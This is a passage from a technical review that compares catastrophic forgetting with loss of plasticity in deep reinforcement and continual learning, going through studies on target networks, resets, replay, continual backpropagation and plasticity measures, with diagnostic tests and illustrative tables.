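If a network adapts to new targets mainly through its last layer, the target network may not need its own copy of the features. *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning* (Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that keeps an old copy of only the last layer and applies it to the current features to compute targets.

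On 15 Atari games, they measured the area under the learning curve, which rewards fast learning as well as high final scores. Removing the target network altogether cost 10%. Keeping an old last layer recovered part of the difference. They then went further and gave the network a chain of last layers, Q₀ to Qₙ, all on top of the same features. The layer Q₀ stays frozen between refreshes, and each of the others learns the targets that the one before it generates:

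loss = Σₖ (r + γ max Qₖ₋₁(s′, a′) − Qₖ(s, a))²

At each refresh, every last layer moves one place down the chain, so the agent works on several successive regression problems at once. With nine trained last layers, it outperformed an agent with a full target network by 6%. With 49, its performance declined slightly, and Vincent and colleagues suspect that the shared features were no longer rich enough to support so many value functions.

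A single set of features can evidently serve the targets of several refreshes, as the forgetting account requires. But those features were trained on all of the targets together, and they kept changing. Training on one set of targets at a time doesn't push an agent's features to suit the next set. This matters in the corridor example, where adding a second last layer would already require the features to distinguish the ninth square from the eighth.

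Saheb Pasand and colleagues start instead from how fast the last layer learns. They use a penalty that encourages isotropic features, the same one used on shuffled CIFAR-10 labels. It projects the features onto random directions and compares each projection with a Gaussian distribution. They added it to PQN, a Q-learning agent that gathers experience from many copies of a game in parallel. The area under the learning curve increased in 51 of 57 Atari games, with a median improvement of 138%. The features kept more independent directions, and fewer units went dormant.

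In the ablations, a method that only made the features' variation equal fell short of the full penalty, as did penalties that used distributions with heavier tails. According to the tracking equation, equal variation should have been enough, because the last layer's speed depends only on how the features vary and covary. Saheb Pasand and colleagues argue that a Gaussian distribution also prevents rare, extreme features from disrupting the last layer. Much of the benefit may also arise in the layers below, where the penalty kept units active. The result supports the importance of well-spread features, but it does not show that a slow last layer was the main problem.

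### Learning without a buffer

On-policy methods such as PPO train on data from the current policy and then discard it. This leaves them no old experience to relearn from after a reset, so both forgetting and loss of plasticity are easier to see in their performance. Dohare and colleagues trained a walking robot with an on-policy method, and its performance collapsed.

Elsayed and Mahmood also ran PPO on robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, for longer than is usual. Performance dropped after the initial learning with Adam, but not with UPGD, their rule that protects useful weights and perturbs useless ones. They credit UPGD with addressing both forgetting and loss of plasticity, but we can't tell from this comparison which one mattered, since UPGD combines protection with noise. Replacing Adam may also have helped, because Adam's steps can become very large when gradients suddenly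 grow. It would be useful to run the non-protecting variant of UPGD here too, since it helped separate the two accounts on label-permuted images.

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO agents with newly initialized ones more systematically. Their agents collected blue jewels and avoided red ones in small mazes. In one condition, each round of training used 100 new mazes, generated in the same way. An agent that kept its weights between rounds became worse at learning the new mazes than one that started each round from random weights.

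Forgetting alone would have left the agent no worse than a fresh one, as on Continual ImageNet. The later rounds were also no harder on average, since the mazes all came from the same source. However, training in successive rounds is less smooth than ordinary training on one task.

Resetting the last layer did not help in this condition or in two others that Juliani and Ash tried, so much of the damage must have been in the layers below. In Atari, by contrast, resetting the last layer alone gave the best results for an agent with a replay buffer. Methods that act on the whole network, such as shrink and perturb or regularisation towards the initial weights, reduced the problem. Layer normalisation restored performance on the training mazes but gave inconsistent results on new ones.

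Plasticity injection did worse than no intervention, but the version tested replaced only the final layer, which can't restore much plasticity. For a linear layer, the output after injection is (W + W₁ − W₂)φ, where only W₁ trains. At the moment of injection this equals Wφ, and the gradient for W₁ is eφᵀ, the same as W would have had. Plain gradient descent therefore changes the layer's output just as it would have without injection. The original method replaced two layers, with a non-linear activation between them, so that the new head could build new features. The failure with PPO is thus weak evidence against injection, and no evidence that the agents had kept their plasticity.

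### When the targets themselves run away

Bootstrapping can also fail while the network learns every target it receives. Suppose a network has a single weight w and predicts a value of w for one state and 2w for the next. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. If the agent trains only on the transition between these two states, each update is

w ← w + α(2γw − w)

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, every step multiplies w by 1.098, so after 100 steps it has grown more than ten-thousandfold. A target network slows this growth but doesn't stop it. The regression between refreshes moves w towards 1.98 times its old value, so the error almost doubles with each refresh. Weissmann and colleagues' bound doesn't rule this out, because ηₙ measures the worst error over all states, and the agent never trains on the second state.

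Nothing useful has been forgotten in this example, and the weight adapts as quickly as ever. But divergence can later cause loss of plasticity, because fitting very large targets damages the features.

The 2022 resetting experiments included failures of this kind. In a task where a simulated figure has to stand up, DrQ's value estimates became far too large and took hundreds of thousands of steps to return to normal. In a pole swing-up task with rare rewards, about 2% of the stored episodes reached the goal, but the critic learned nothing from them and collapsed to a trivial solution. Resets solved both problems. They give the agent another chance to find a stable solution, so their success alone doesn't show whether the cause was loss of plasticity or unstable bootstrapping.

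Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tried to tell them apart by training SAC on three simulated robot tasks with random noise in the observations or actions. They compared the plain agent with versions that used resets, layer normalisation or both. During training, they repeatedly measured plasticity by adding random offsets to the critic's predictions and recording the fraction of the resulting error that a fixed number of training steps removed. They also tracked the largest value estimate in each batch.

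On the running four-legged robot, most agents that failed to beat random behaviour had suffered a catastrophic loss of plasticity, and noise made this more common. The advantage of resets grew with observation noise. At the strongest noise level, the plain agent's value estimates diverged. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that unstable bootstrapping is the dominant failure in the most challenging noisy settings, and that loss of plasticity alone tends to cause only gradual declines.

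The evidence for "dominant" comes mainly from that one task. On the walking humanoid, the other difficult task, value estimates did not diverge. All four versions of the agent scored similarly there at the highest noise level, so neither unstable bootstrapping nor loss of plasticity explains much of that failure. Agents often failed on this task with only a mild loss of plasticity, and some failed without any noise. On the easiest task, a two-legged walker, noise left the critics more plastic on average, and plasticity had a slight negative correlation with the final score.

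Their finding casts doubt on the clearest demonstrations of the primacy bias. One agent in those demonstrations was trained 100,000 times on its first 100 transitions, and another failed even with good data. Both were SAC agents learning to make a four-legged robot run, the same method and task on which the value estimates diverged. Bordne and Biedenkapp also cite Hussing and colleagues (2024), who attribute the primacy bias to values diverging early in training because the first data cover so few actions. A newly initialised agent would avoid that divergence whether or not the old network could still learn.

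Unstable bootstrapping doesn't explain the interference that Fedus and colleagues measured with a frozen target network, though. Nor does it explain why a network trained on the values of successive Up n Down policies fell behind a fresh one, since those targets involved no bootstrapping. It is also an unlikely cause of the plateau in Phoenix. Injection preserves the network's predictions, even wildly inflated ones, and Nikishin and colleagues warn that it is unsuitable for agents whose weights have diverged. An agent that doubles its score after injection probably had reasonable value estimates and a head that had stopped improving them.

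## Which account fits an agent that learns a sequence of tasks?

An agent's targets also shift when its environment changes, for example when it moves to another game, two rewards swap places or a simulated robot gets heavier. If the agent later returns to an earlier task, the same run can reveal both forgetting and loss of plasticity. Its score at the start of the return visit depends on how much it has kept. Comparing its improvement during the visit with that of a newly initialised agent given the same amount of practice shows whether it can still learn. The inputs usually change along with the targets, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of the targets.

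### Atari games in rotation

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained Rainbow on five Atari games in a fixed rotation, with 20 million frames per visit. They kept the weights and the replay buffer from game to game. The buffer holds only a million frames, so when the agent returned to a game, the buffer no longer held any frames from it.

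In most games the Rainbow agent did well on its first visit, but on later visits it learned more slowly, usually finished with a lower score and eventually stopped improving. Abbas and colleagues compared it with an idealised reset agent, whose learning curve repeats that of a fresh agent's first visit. Rainbow fell below this curve, so forgetting alone can't explain the decline. They saw the same pattern with ten games, with shorter and longer visits, and with plain DQN. The main results average only five runs.

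The state of the network also suggests loss of plasticity. In the game Alien, the weights moved only a fifth as far on the tenth visit as on the first, although the loss had grown. Almost all the units in the hidden layers nearest the output had gone silent. In an agent that played only Alien for as many frames, the weights still moved 75% as far.

Replacing ReLU with CReLU, which keeps one of each unit's two outputs active unless its pre-activation is exactly zero, let the agent match or beat the reset curve in all five games. CReLU and ReLU did about equally well when agents trained on a single game from scratch, so CReLU is not simply a better activation function.

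The repaired agent still had to learn each game again on every visit. Abbas and colleagues compared it with a Rainbow agent that played one game for 200 million frames without interruption. The gap widened with each visit, except in Atlantis and Boxing, where a single visit is enough to reach a good score. They took this as a sign of catastrophic interference, which is reasonable because an agent that starts over each time never gets far beyond what it can learn in 20 million frames, while the uninterrupted agent keeps building on what it knows. But the comparison doesn't show whether the agent lost its features for each game or only the layers that turned them into values.

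### Protecting old knowledge or renewing the network

Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in environments that change gradually. Successor features ψ(s, a) are the discounted sum of the features that an agent expects to encounter after taking action a in state s. If the reward is a sum of those features weighted by w, the value is Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)ᵀw, which separates the prediction of future features from the reward they bring.

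In their first environment, an agent in a four-room maze earned +1 for reaching a green box and −1 for a yellow one. The rewards then swapped, and the agent went through the pair of tasks twice. The floor was slippery throughout, so a random action sometimes replaced the agent's choice, with a probability that followed a noisy sine wave. In the second environment, four simulated bodies learned to walk or run while their mass changed every ten episodes.

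Two of the methods they compared renew parts of the network. One re-initialises the last layer halfway through training, and the other is continual backpropagation, which they tested only on the simulated bodies. Two others protect old knowledge, namely a version of EWC and synaptic consolidation. Synaptic consolidation links the trained weights θ₁ to a chain of slower copies, each of which moves towards its neighbours:

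θₖ ← θₖ + ηₖ [gₖ₋₁(θₖ₋₁ − θₖ) + gₖ(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)]

The rates ηₖ and the link strengths g get smaller along the chain, so later copies change slowly and pull the trained weights back towards older values.

Both protective methods beat the re-initialised last layer in the maze, and on the simulated bodies they beat both renewal methods. Consolidating successor features worked best overall, although consolidating ordinary Q-values did better when the mass changed only mildly. Chua and colleagues conclude that instability was the main limit on performance.

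The evidence for that diagnosis is weaker than the evidence for the method. The researchers acknowledge that they do not measure plasticity directly, and they do not compare the trained agents with fresh ones at later stages. Re-initialising the last layer once can't repair damage in the layers below, so its poor result doesn't show that those layers were healthy. Consolidation also limits how far the weights can drift, and the last copy in the chain decays towards zero, which may help to preserve plasticity. The experimental design also favours retention, because Liu and Mou found that networks lose less plasticity when targets change gradually, and a sine wave keeps returning to earlier conditions. However, consolidation still helped when the drift was not periodic, so recurring conditions don't fully explain its benefit.

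A new last layer is not enough for the agent to adapt to the reward swap. Swapping the rewards reverses the sign of w, so the values of a fixed policy also reverse sign, and changing w is enough to update them. But the agent should now walk to the other box, so ψ must change too. The same view requires opposite behaviour in the two tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes this kind of conflict between objectives from catastrophic forgetting, because an agent that follows the new objective has to give up its old answer.

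Anand and Precup (2026), in *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, ran a smaller experiment without hidden layers. Their method adds two value estimates together, a permanent one that learns slowly and a transient one that adapts quickly. They tested it on a chain of seven states with a reward at each end, changing the size of the rewards every 50 episodes. A Q-learning agent that reset its weights at every change did worst. One that kept its weights did better but adapted slowly, because its old estimates were wrong. The combined method readjusted within five episodes, using a single feature for the transient estimate. Resets could only hurt in this experiment because the old weights were worth keeping and the agents, which were all linear with fixed features, had no hidden units that could die.

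### Forgetting in several kinds of agent

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents to park a simulated car in perpendicular, slightly diagonal, steeply diagonal and parallel spaces, for 500,000 steps each. They compared PPO, SAC and Drama, which trains a PPO agent inside a learned model of the environment, and kept testing each agent on all four tasks.

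PPO and Drama lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after the first change of task. SAC kept its skill until about step 1.25 million. Its replay buffer holds a million transitions, so the perpendicular examples had begun to drop out by then. When the researchers mixed the four tasks from the start, all three agents did about as well as when they learned each task separately, so the networks were large enough for all four, and learning them in sequence caused the loss. Adding EWC to PPO reduced the average drop in success on earlier tasks only from 0.90 to 0.76.

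When the agents trained in the reverse order, they started with parallel parking, which none of them learned well. They then reached lower success rates on the other three tasks than agents that trained on those tasks alone. Forgetting parallel parking can't explain that. Early training had made later learning harder, much as it does in the primacy bias.

Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget the Critic*, repeated a sequence of five related tasks four times. In a maze game, a DQN agent's score on the first task fell during its second round of training on that task. They suggest this happened because the small replay buffer was still full of experience from the fifth task. Their method stores past Q-values, refreshes them when their task returns and penalises the network for drifting away from them. Averaged over the whole run, it raised the score on the first task from 0.69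 to 0.94 and on the fifth from 0.46 to 0.87.

Double DQN, which reduces overestimated targets but does not protect old knowledge, scored 0.89 on the first task and 0.60 on the fifth. Much of plain DQN's trouble with the first task may therefore have come from unstable values. Poole and colleagues also tested an agent whose buffer could hold one complete cycle. It did well at first but declined in the fourth cycle. They call this forgetting, but the buffer still held examples of every task, so loss of plasticity or unstable values would explain the decline at least as well.

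It is unclear how forgetting depends on task similarity. In classification, *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports that a network forgets its first task more when a later task shares fewer classes with the first. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found no statistically significant effect of similarity alone in a hundred trials of Q-learning on tasks of finding a route through a graph. However, Graham's agents stored each value separately in a table, so they could not forget through shared weights as a network does. The parking tasks differ only in the angle of the space, and PPO forgot the first task almost immediately.

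### When an earlier task spoils the next one

*Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) examines negative transfer, in which earlier training makes a new task harder to learn than it is from scratch. In Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, fresh SAC and PPO agents could learn to push an object past a wall. Agents that had first learned to sweep an object into a hole failed at it completely, even though nothing restricted how their weights could change.

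This is a loss of plasticity when measured against a fresh network, but it does not look like general damage. The same agents did much better on a third task, closing a window, although networks may be able to learn that task despite more damage. The agents showed some symptoms of lost plasticity but not others, and four remedies, including CReLU and resetting dormant units, did not solve the problem. Ahn and colleagues then ran 780 two-task experiments and found that the harm depended on the pair of tasks, their order and the algorithm, and was generally greater with PPO than with SAC.

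Ahn and colleagues reset the learning network but also fed it features from a second network that stored the earlier tasks. The learning network still struggled to push the object past the wall, whereas a reset network without those features succeeded. This suggests that the old features themselves did harm, although the forgetting account assumes that they are worth reusing.

Their remedy uses two networks, the first of which learns each new task from random weights. The second learns offline to imitate the first, and also trains on a small stored sample of behaviour from earlier tasks so that it retains them all. The table shows results for SAC on a sequence of eight tasks that Ahn and colleagues chose for its severe negative transfer. The transfer score is the success rate on each new task minus the success rate when training on that task from scratch. The forgetting score is how far the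 success rate on a task later falls from its earlier best.

| Method | Transfer (higher is better) | Forgetting (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.500 | 0.504 |
| EWC | −0.457 | 0.512 |
| ClonEx, which imitates stored past behaviour | −0.513 | 0.005 |
| ClonEx with CReLU | −0.558 | 0.067 |
| Reset & Distill | −0.041 | 0.008 |

ClonEx almost eliminated forgetting and left negative transfer as bad as before. The two failures can therefore occur together and need separate remedies.

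### Slow learning that fits neither account

Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, trained PPO agents on ten successive sets of tasks in which an agent combines objects in the right order. With very diverse sets, success on the newest set levelled off, reaching 0.81 on the tenth. Success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 by the end, although the agent never trained on it again, which is the opposite of forgetting. The levelling off is not clearly a loss of plasticity either, since the agent reached only 0.77 on the first set, when it was fresh. Continual backpropagation, replay and separate last layers did not restore the improvement on new sets. Seth and colleagues suggest that training kept refining what all the sets had in common at the expense of what was specific to each.

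Too little exploration can also look like lost plasticity. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, followed PPO agents through updates to the card game Slay the Spire 2. After one update weakened a card that an agent relied on, the agent recovered its win rate within hours. It still played the old version of the game as well as an agent that had stayed on that version. But when the researchers restored the card's original rule, the agent turned the card down all 156 times it was offered. After 400 to 500 million further decisions, the agent chose the card only about half as often as it once had.

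The network could still learn after 3.5 billion decisions, adapting to an update at least as fast as a fresh network that had learned to imitate it. The agent was slow to adapt because it had stopped trying the card and so got almost no evidence that the card was good again. Wang and colleagues credit small learning steps with keeping the network adaptable. An earlier agent trained with larger steps had nearly half its units dormant and fitted new targets far worse than an untrained network.

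### How the design of a study favours one account

| Study | What changes | Return visits | Main score | Failure it emphasises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues | Atari game | Several | Reward on the current game | Loss of plasticity, then forgetting |
| Chua and colleagues | Slipperiness and rewards, or body mass | Rewards return once, similar masses recur | Reward on the current task | Forgetting |
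| Nolle and colleagues | Parking angle | None | Success on every task | Forgetting |
| Ahn and colleagues | Robot-arm task | None | Separate scores for transfer and forgetting | Negative transfer |
| Poole and colleagues | Rules or difficulty of a game | Three | Average return over all tasks | Forgetting |

When tasks are similar, old knowledge remains useful, so methods that protect it tend to look good. Abbas and colleagues saw this in some games when they rotated an agent through versions of a single game. In Freeway, the agent relearned faster when it returned to a version and beat its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it held its level in all but one version. In Breakout, its scores fell, most sharply in versions that give the player new ways to control the ball. Old knowledge may not help if the best way to play changes, even when the versions look similar on screen.

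Poole and colleagues point out that studies of plasticity often return agents to earlier tasks, while studies of forgetting rarely do. Repeating the tasks reveals a gradual decline that a single pass would miss, but an agent can recover quickly on an earlier task either because it learns quickly or because it never lost the skill. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) treats quick recovery as a proxy for plasticity, although its agents keep an archive of policies from the first pass.

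The choice of score can change which agent ranks higher. As an invented example, suppose one agent resets before each of five tasks and reaches 90% on the current task and 0% on the others. A second agent protects its old knowledge and reaches 60% on all five. The first agent ranks higher if only the current task counts, but its average over all five tasks is 18%, compared with 60% for the second. The timing of tests also matters. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* notes that performance on old tasks can drop sharply when a new task begins and partly recover later, which a test at the end of each task would miss.

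Even separate scores can be misleading, because an agent can't forget a task it never learned. In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, PPO often had lower forgetting scores than SAC under ordinary training, but it had also learned fewer of the tasks.

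## How can the two failures be told apart, and can they share a cause?

Four tests on saved copies of a network can often distinguish forgetting from loss of plasticity. They require one copy saved when the target last changed and another saved at the end of an earlier task.

1. Train a fresh network on the current target, with the same data, optimiser and number of steps as the declining run. If the fresh network does better, the run's history has harmed it.
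2. Freeze the features of the copy from the start of the current task and refit its last layer to the current target until it converges. The result is what the network could have achieved by changing the last layer alone.
3. Take the same copy, reset only its last layer (and the optimiser's running averages for that layer), and train all layers on the current target as usual. If this beats the original run, the old last layer was holding the network back, either directly or through the gradients it passes down.
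4. Freeze the same features again and refit a last layer to an earlier target. Then do the same with the copy from the end of that earlier task. A lower score now means that the network has lost features it once had.

The refits need many more examples than features, because otherwise the last layer could match any target. They also need separate examples for scoring, except under random relabelling.

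The next table uses invented numbers for a run that reached 80% accuracy on its earlier tasks and has fallen to 60% on the current one. When the earlier task ended, a last layer refitted to it scored 79%. Each row is one possible set of test results.

| Fresh network | Last layer refitted to current target | Last layer reset, all layers trained | Last layer refitted to earlier target | Likely explanation |
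|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 78% | The current target is harder than earlier ones, and neither failure is evident |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 52% | Forgetting without loss of plasticity |
| 75% | 78% | 77% | 78% | Good features, but a last layer that adapts too slowly |
| 75% | 55% | 74% | 78% | The old last layer keeps the layers below from learning |
| 75% | 55% | 60% | 78% | Loss of plasticity below the last layer, without forgetting |
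| 75% | 55% | 60% | 52% | Both failures |

For example, suppose the results are 75%, 55%, 60% and 78%. The fresh network's 15-point lead, 75% against 60%, shows that the run's history did harm. The old features do not suit the new target, since refitting gives only 55%, and a new last layer does not help the network learn better ones. But the network has kept the old features, since they still fit the earlier target almost as well as before, at 78%.

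### Results that remain ambiguous

A network that performs the same as a fresh one may still have lost plasticity, because useful features from earlier training can offset slower learning. Training an earlier copy from the same run on the current target can help detect this. If the earlier copy outperforms both the current and fresh networks, the run has lost something since that copy was saved. Refitting the current network's last layer then shows whether it lost useful features.

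A drop on the earlier target shows that the network lost features, but not that they would have helped with the current one. Refitting a last layer to the current target on the earlier copy's features tests this. If that gives 78%, the lost features would have been enough, and forgetting explains the decline. A result of 55% would mean that the network did forget, but that the forgetting doesn't explain the decline.

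The pattern for a slow last layer is the hardest to interpret. By the usual definition it counts as loss of plasticity, because a fresh network does better, yet every layer below the last is intact. The same results could also arise if the network starts each task with good features, overwrites them in the first few hundred steps and then rebuilds them, as the forgetting account predicts under label permutation. Refitting the last layer to an earlier target can't distinguish these explanations under label permutation, because the earlier target is the current one with its classes renamed, so refitting to either gives the same accuracy. The experimenter would have to refit the last layer repeatedly during a task. If the refit accuracy dipped and then recovered, that would point to overwriting, and if it stayed flat, to a slow last layer.

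When the two failures appear together, the tests can't show whether they arose separately, one led to the other, or something else caused both.

Some settings need a different baseline. A fresh language model is untrained, so the sensible comparison is with the same model before its latest round of training. In reinforcement learning, the experimenter has to freeze the bootstrapped targets and give both networks the same stored experience so that they learn the same thing. Plasticity injection offers a similar comparison for the upper layers of a running agent without changing its predictions. Elsayed and Mahmood's two metrics include none of these comparisons.

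### Why a successful remedy does not identify the cause

It is risky to skip the tests and infer the cause of a decline from the remedy that fixes it, because the same remedy can work against both failures. Experience replay is the classic remedy for forgetting, but Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) used it against loss of plasticity in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, and the decline disappeared.

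Ordinary fully connected networks got worse on all three sequences of tasks tested. The first was a regression problem in which one bit of the input flipped every 10,000 examples. The second used handwritten digits and shuffled the pixels anew for each of 7,000 tasks. In the third, the network estimated the values of states in 5,000 small, randomly generated chains, using bootstrapped targets.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang used an unusual form of replay. They put the 100 most recent examples, with their targets, into the network's input next to the example it had to predict, and took gradient steps only on new examples. The network was a Transformer, the type behind most language models, reduced to its attention layers. Its performance improved over successive tasks and showed no decline. On the digits, the Transformer eventually beat the fully connected network despite having less than 1% as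 many weights.

In the regression problem, the buffer's 100 examples make up 1% of a task, so for the remaining 99% it held nothing from the previous task and could hardly have worked by preserving old knowledge. The researchers conjecture that the Transformer learned in context, meaning that it learned a general procedure for inferring the current rule from the examples in its input. If so, the target would have stopped shifting, because one fixed function can give the right output on every task when the input includes the examples. The weights would not have to change for each new task, so the method would remove much of the need for plasticity instead of restoring plasticity.

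Wang, Chandra and Zhang call in-context learning only one possible explanation, and the experiments don't rule out others. A recurrent network and a fully connected network given the same buffer learned nothing useful on the regression and chain problems, so replay alone was not enough. But the experiments included no Transformer without a buffer, so the type of network may account for part of the result.

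Continual backpropagation restores plasticity by regularly resetting little-used units, but Jučas (2025), in *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that it also increases forgetting. Jučas trained a network with three hidden layers of 400 units on 2,500 tasks of digits with shuffled pixels, and brought back the first task every 100 tasks. The thesis compared continual backpropagation with methods including plain SGD, Adam, a penalty on large weights, and shrink and perturb.

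Networks trained with continual backpropagation forgot the most, both on tasks they had seen once and on the task that kept returning. After 25 returns, they remembered the first task no longer than before. Networks trained with SGD or Adam remembered more of the first task but learned new tasks much less well. The experiments that established continual backpropagation measured each network's performance on its current task. When the pixels change, old features are of little use for the next task, so losing them barely affects that score.

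The resets themselves are only part of the problem. Continual backpropagation chooses which units to reset from a running average of their usefulness,

u ← ηu + (1 − η) × (usefulness on the current example)

and lowering η reduced forgetting of the returning task substantially. Since η affects only the choice of units, some of the forgetting must come from resetting units that still matter. Jučas suggests that a lower η gives past usefulness more weight, but in this formula it gives it less, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

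Gentler resets also reduced forgetting. Resetting only half of a chosen unit's weights fully preserved plasticity and slightly improved memory for tasks seen once. When the weights were shrunk and given a little noise instead of being replaced, memory improved much more, but the networks lost some plasticity. All these results come from one small dataset, and Jučas tested old tasks with the network's current last layer, so some of the measured forgetting may reflect changes in that layer rather than lost features. But the networks that forgot most were also those whose hidden-layer outputs on the first task had changed most, which suggests that features were lost too.

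A remedy may repair one failure while worsening the other or leaving it unchanged. Abbas and colleagues, for example, used CReLU to restore their agents' ability to learn, but this did not resolve the interference between games. A higher score after a remedy shows only that the remedy's net effect on that score was positive.

### What measures without labels can miss

Another shortcut is to measure the network's internals, such as the rank of its features, the rank of its neural tangent kernel or the share of its units that are active. These measures require only the network and some inputs, not the new target. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that such measures can look excellent in a network that can't learn its next target at all.

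Their simplest counterexample is a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = vᵀ ReLU(Wx), and n = 100 possible inputs, each with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. The last-layer weights v are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input. W makes each of the first 98 inputs activate its own hidden unit with an output of ½, while the last two inputs activate none. The feature matrix and the kernel therefore both have rank 98 out of a possible 100.

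Now let the target be 0 for the first 98 inputs, 1 for the 99th and −1 for the 100th. The network is already right on the first 98, so they produce no gradient. It is wrong on the last two, but every hidden unit has zero output and zero slope, so no weight gets a gradient from them either. The loss stays at 0.01 whatever the step size or batch. If the hidden weights were random and the hidden layer wide enough, a single gradient step would almost certainly remove nearly all of the loss.

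Rank measures how many targets a network can move towards, but not whether the next target is one of them. The same network could easily learn any target that differs from the current one only on the first 98 inputs.

Other label-free measures would have caught this case. The guarantee for random weights requires a hidden layer whose width grows faster than n², but only 98 hidden units ever fire in the stuck network, so a count of dead units would reveal the problem. The ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest would also reveal it, because two eigenvalues are zero. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* argues that this ratio determines plasticity when nothing is known about the next task. When something is known, however, the ratio can wrongly indicate a loss of plasticity. For example, if the next task only renames the classes, the last layer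 can learn the new names even from fully collapsed, extremely ill-conditioned features.

Wang and colleagues then tested such measures on networks saved throughout training on a slowly changing regression problem and on MNIST with shuffled pixels. They recorded how much each network reduced its loss within a few steps on a new task, then calculated how often each measure correctly predicted which of two networks was more trainable. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

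| Measure | Uses the new labels? | Slowly changing regression | MNIST with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | Yes | 98.7% | 90.6% |
| Rank of the curvature matrix | Yes | 73.4% | 82.1% |
| Kernel rank | No | 76.5% | Not tested |
| Effective rank of the features | No | 69.8% | 85.8% |
| Share of active units | No | 67.1% | 34.6% |

These figures are for the loss reduction after one step. Optimization readiness is their own measure. With g the gradient on the whole new task, ĝ the gradient on a small batch and L the loss, it equals

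(‖g‖² / L) × (‖g‖² / E‖ĝ‖²)

The first factor is large when the gradient is strong relative to the remaining loss, and the second when small batches agree with one another. Wang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions and with a small enough step size, the full measure sets a lower limit on the progress in one step. In a further test on pictures of clothing, the squared gradient norm alone reached 96.5%, compared with 97.1% for the full measure, so most of the advantage seems to come simply from using the labels.

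Feature rank ordered 86% of the pairs correctly on the shuffled digits, while the share of active units did worse than guessing. Both test problems change the inputs and keep the labelling rule fixed, so they don't show how these measures perform when only the targets change. Optimization readiness also can't give advance warning, because computing it requires the new labels.

Comparing a network with a fresh one can also miss lost plasticity. The saved networks learned new tasks best after some training and then gradually got worse, so a network can lose much of its peak plasticity before it falls behind a fresh one.

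### How one property could cause both failures

The two failures could have a common cause, and the neural tangent kernel G = JJᵀ shows how. With a squared-error loss, a small gradient step on example j changes the network's output on example i by

−α Gᵢⱼ rⱼ

where rⱼ is the error on example j and α is the step size. The off-diagonal entries of G therefore measure how much training on one example disturbs another, and the eigenvalues of G determine how fast the errors shrink.

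Take two examples with

G = [1, c; c, 1]

whose eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c. If c = 0.9, a step on one example moves the output on the other 90% as far. If the two targets require opposite changes, training on either example undoes the other. Training on both together is slow as well. With α = 0.5, the part of the error that the two examples share falls to 5% in one step, while the difference between their errors stays at 95%. If c = 0, neither example disturbs the other, and both errors halve. Gradients that point in nearly the same direction thus cause interference and slow learning at once.

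Each failure can also occur without the other. With c = 0.3, both parts of the error shrink quickly, but long training on one example still changes the other's output by 30% as much. If the off-diagonal entries are zero and the diagonal entries are 1 and 0.01, neither example interferes with the other, but the second learns a hundred times more slowly than the first.

*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) derives a formula that predicts forgetting from the kernel. The formula is exact when only a linear last layer is trained on frozen features, with a squared-error loss, until it converges. For deep networks in which all layers are trained, it is an approximation around the starting weights.

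To show that the two failures share a cause in real networks, an experiment would have to change one property and find that both failures change with it. Loss of plasticity could be measured by the performance gap with a fresh network, and forgetting by the drop in performance on an earlier target. Three recent lines of work propose a common cause, and some come closer to this standard than others.

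### Churn

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, studied churn, the uncontrolled change in a network's predictions for states outside the batch it has just trained on. In the kernel example, churn is the effect of c. It occurs at every training step and need not be harmful, because some of these changes may improve the predictions. Forgetting results when harmful churn accumulates.

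Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* that churn got worse as plasticity declined in agents learning a series of tasks. They attribute this to a gradual fall in the rank of the kernel. Their method, C-CHAIN, continually reduces churn during training, which helped prevent the loss of rank. It outperformed other remedies on four collections of control tasks and games. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* also attributes plasticity loss to churn and falling kernel rank together, and proposes a new type of layer to counter them.

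The success of C-CHAIN supports the claim that churn contributes to loss of plasticity, and because it comes from an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a correlation. But C-CHAIN also changes the size of the training steps. Wu and colleagues summarise it as suppressing the kernel's off-diagonal entries while adjusting step size, and Tang and colleagues themselves report the effect on step size. Steps of the wrong size can reduce plasticity on their own, as happens when weights grow. A control that adjusted step size in the same way without reducing churn would separate the two effects. Better learning also doesn't show that an agent forgets less. Testing that would require measuring performance on earlier tasks.

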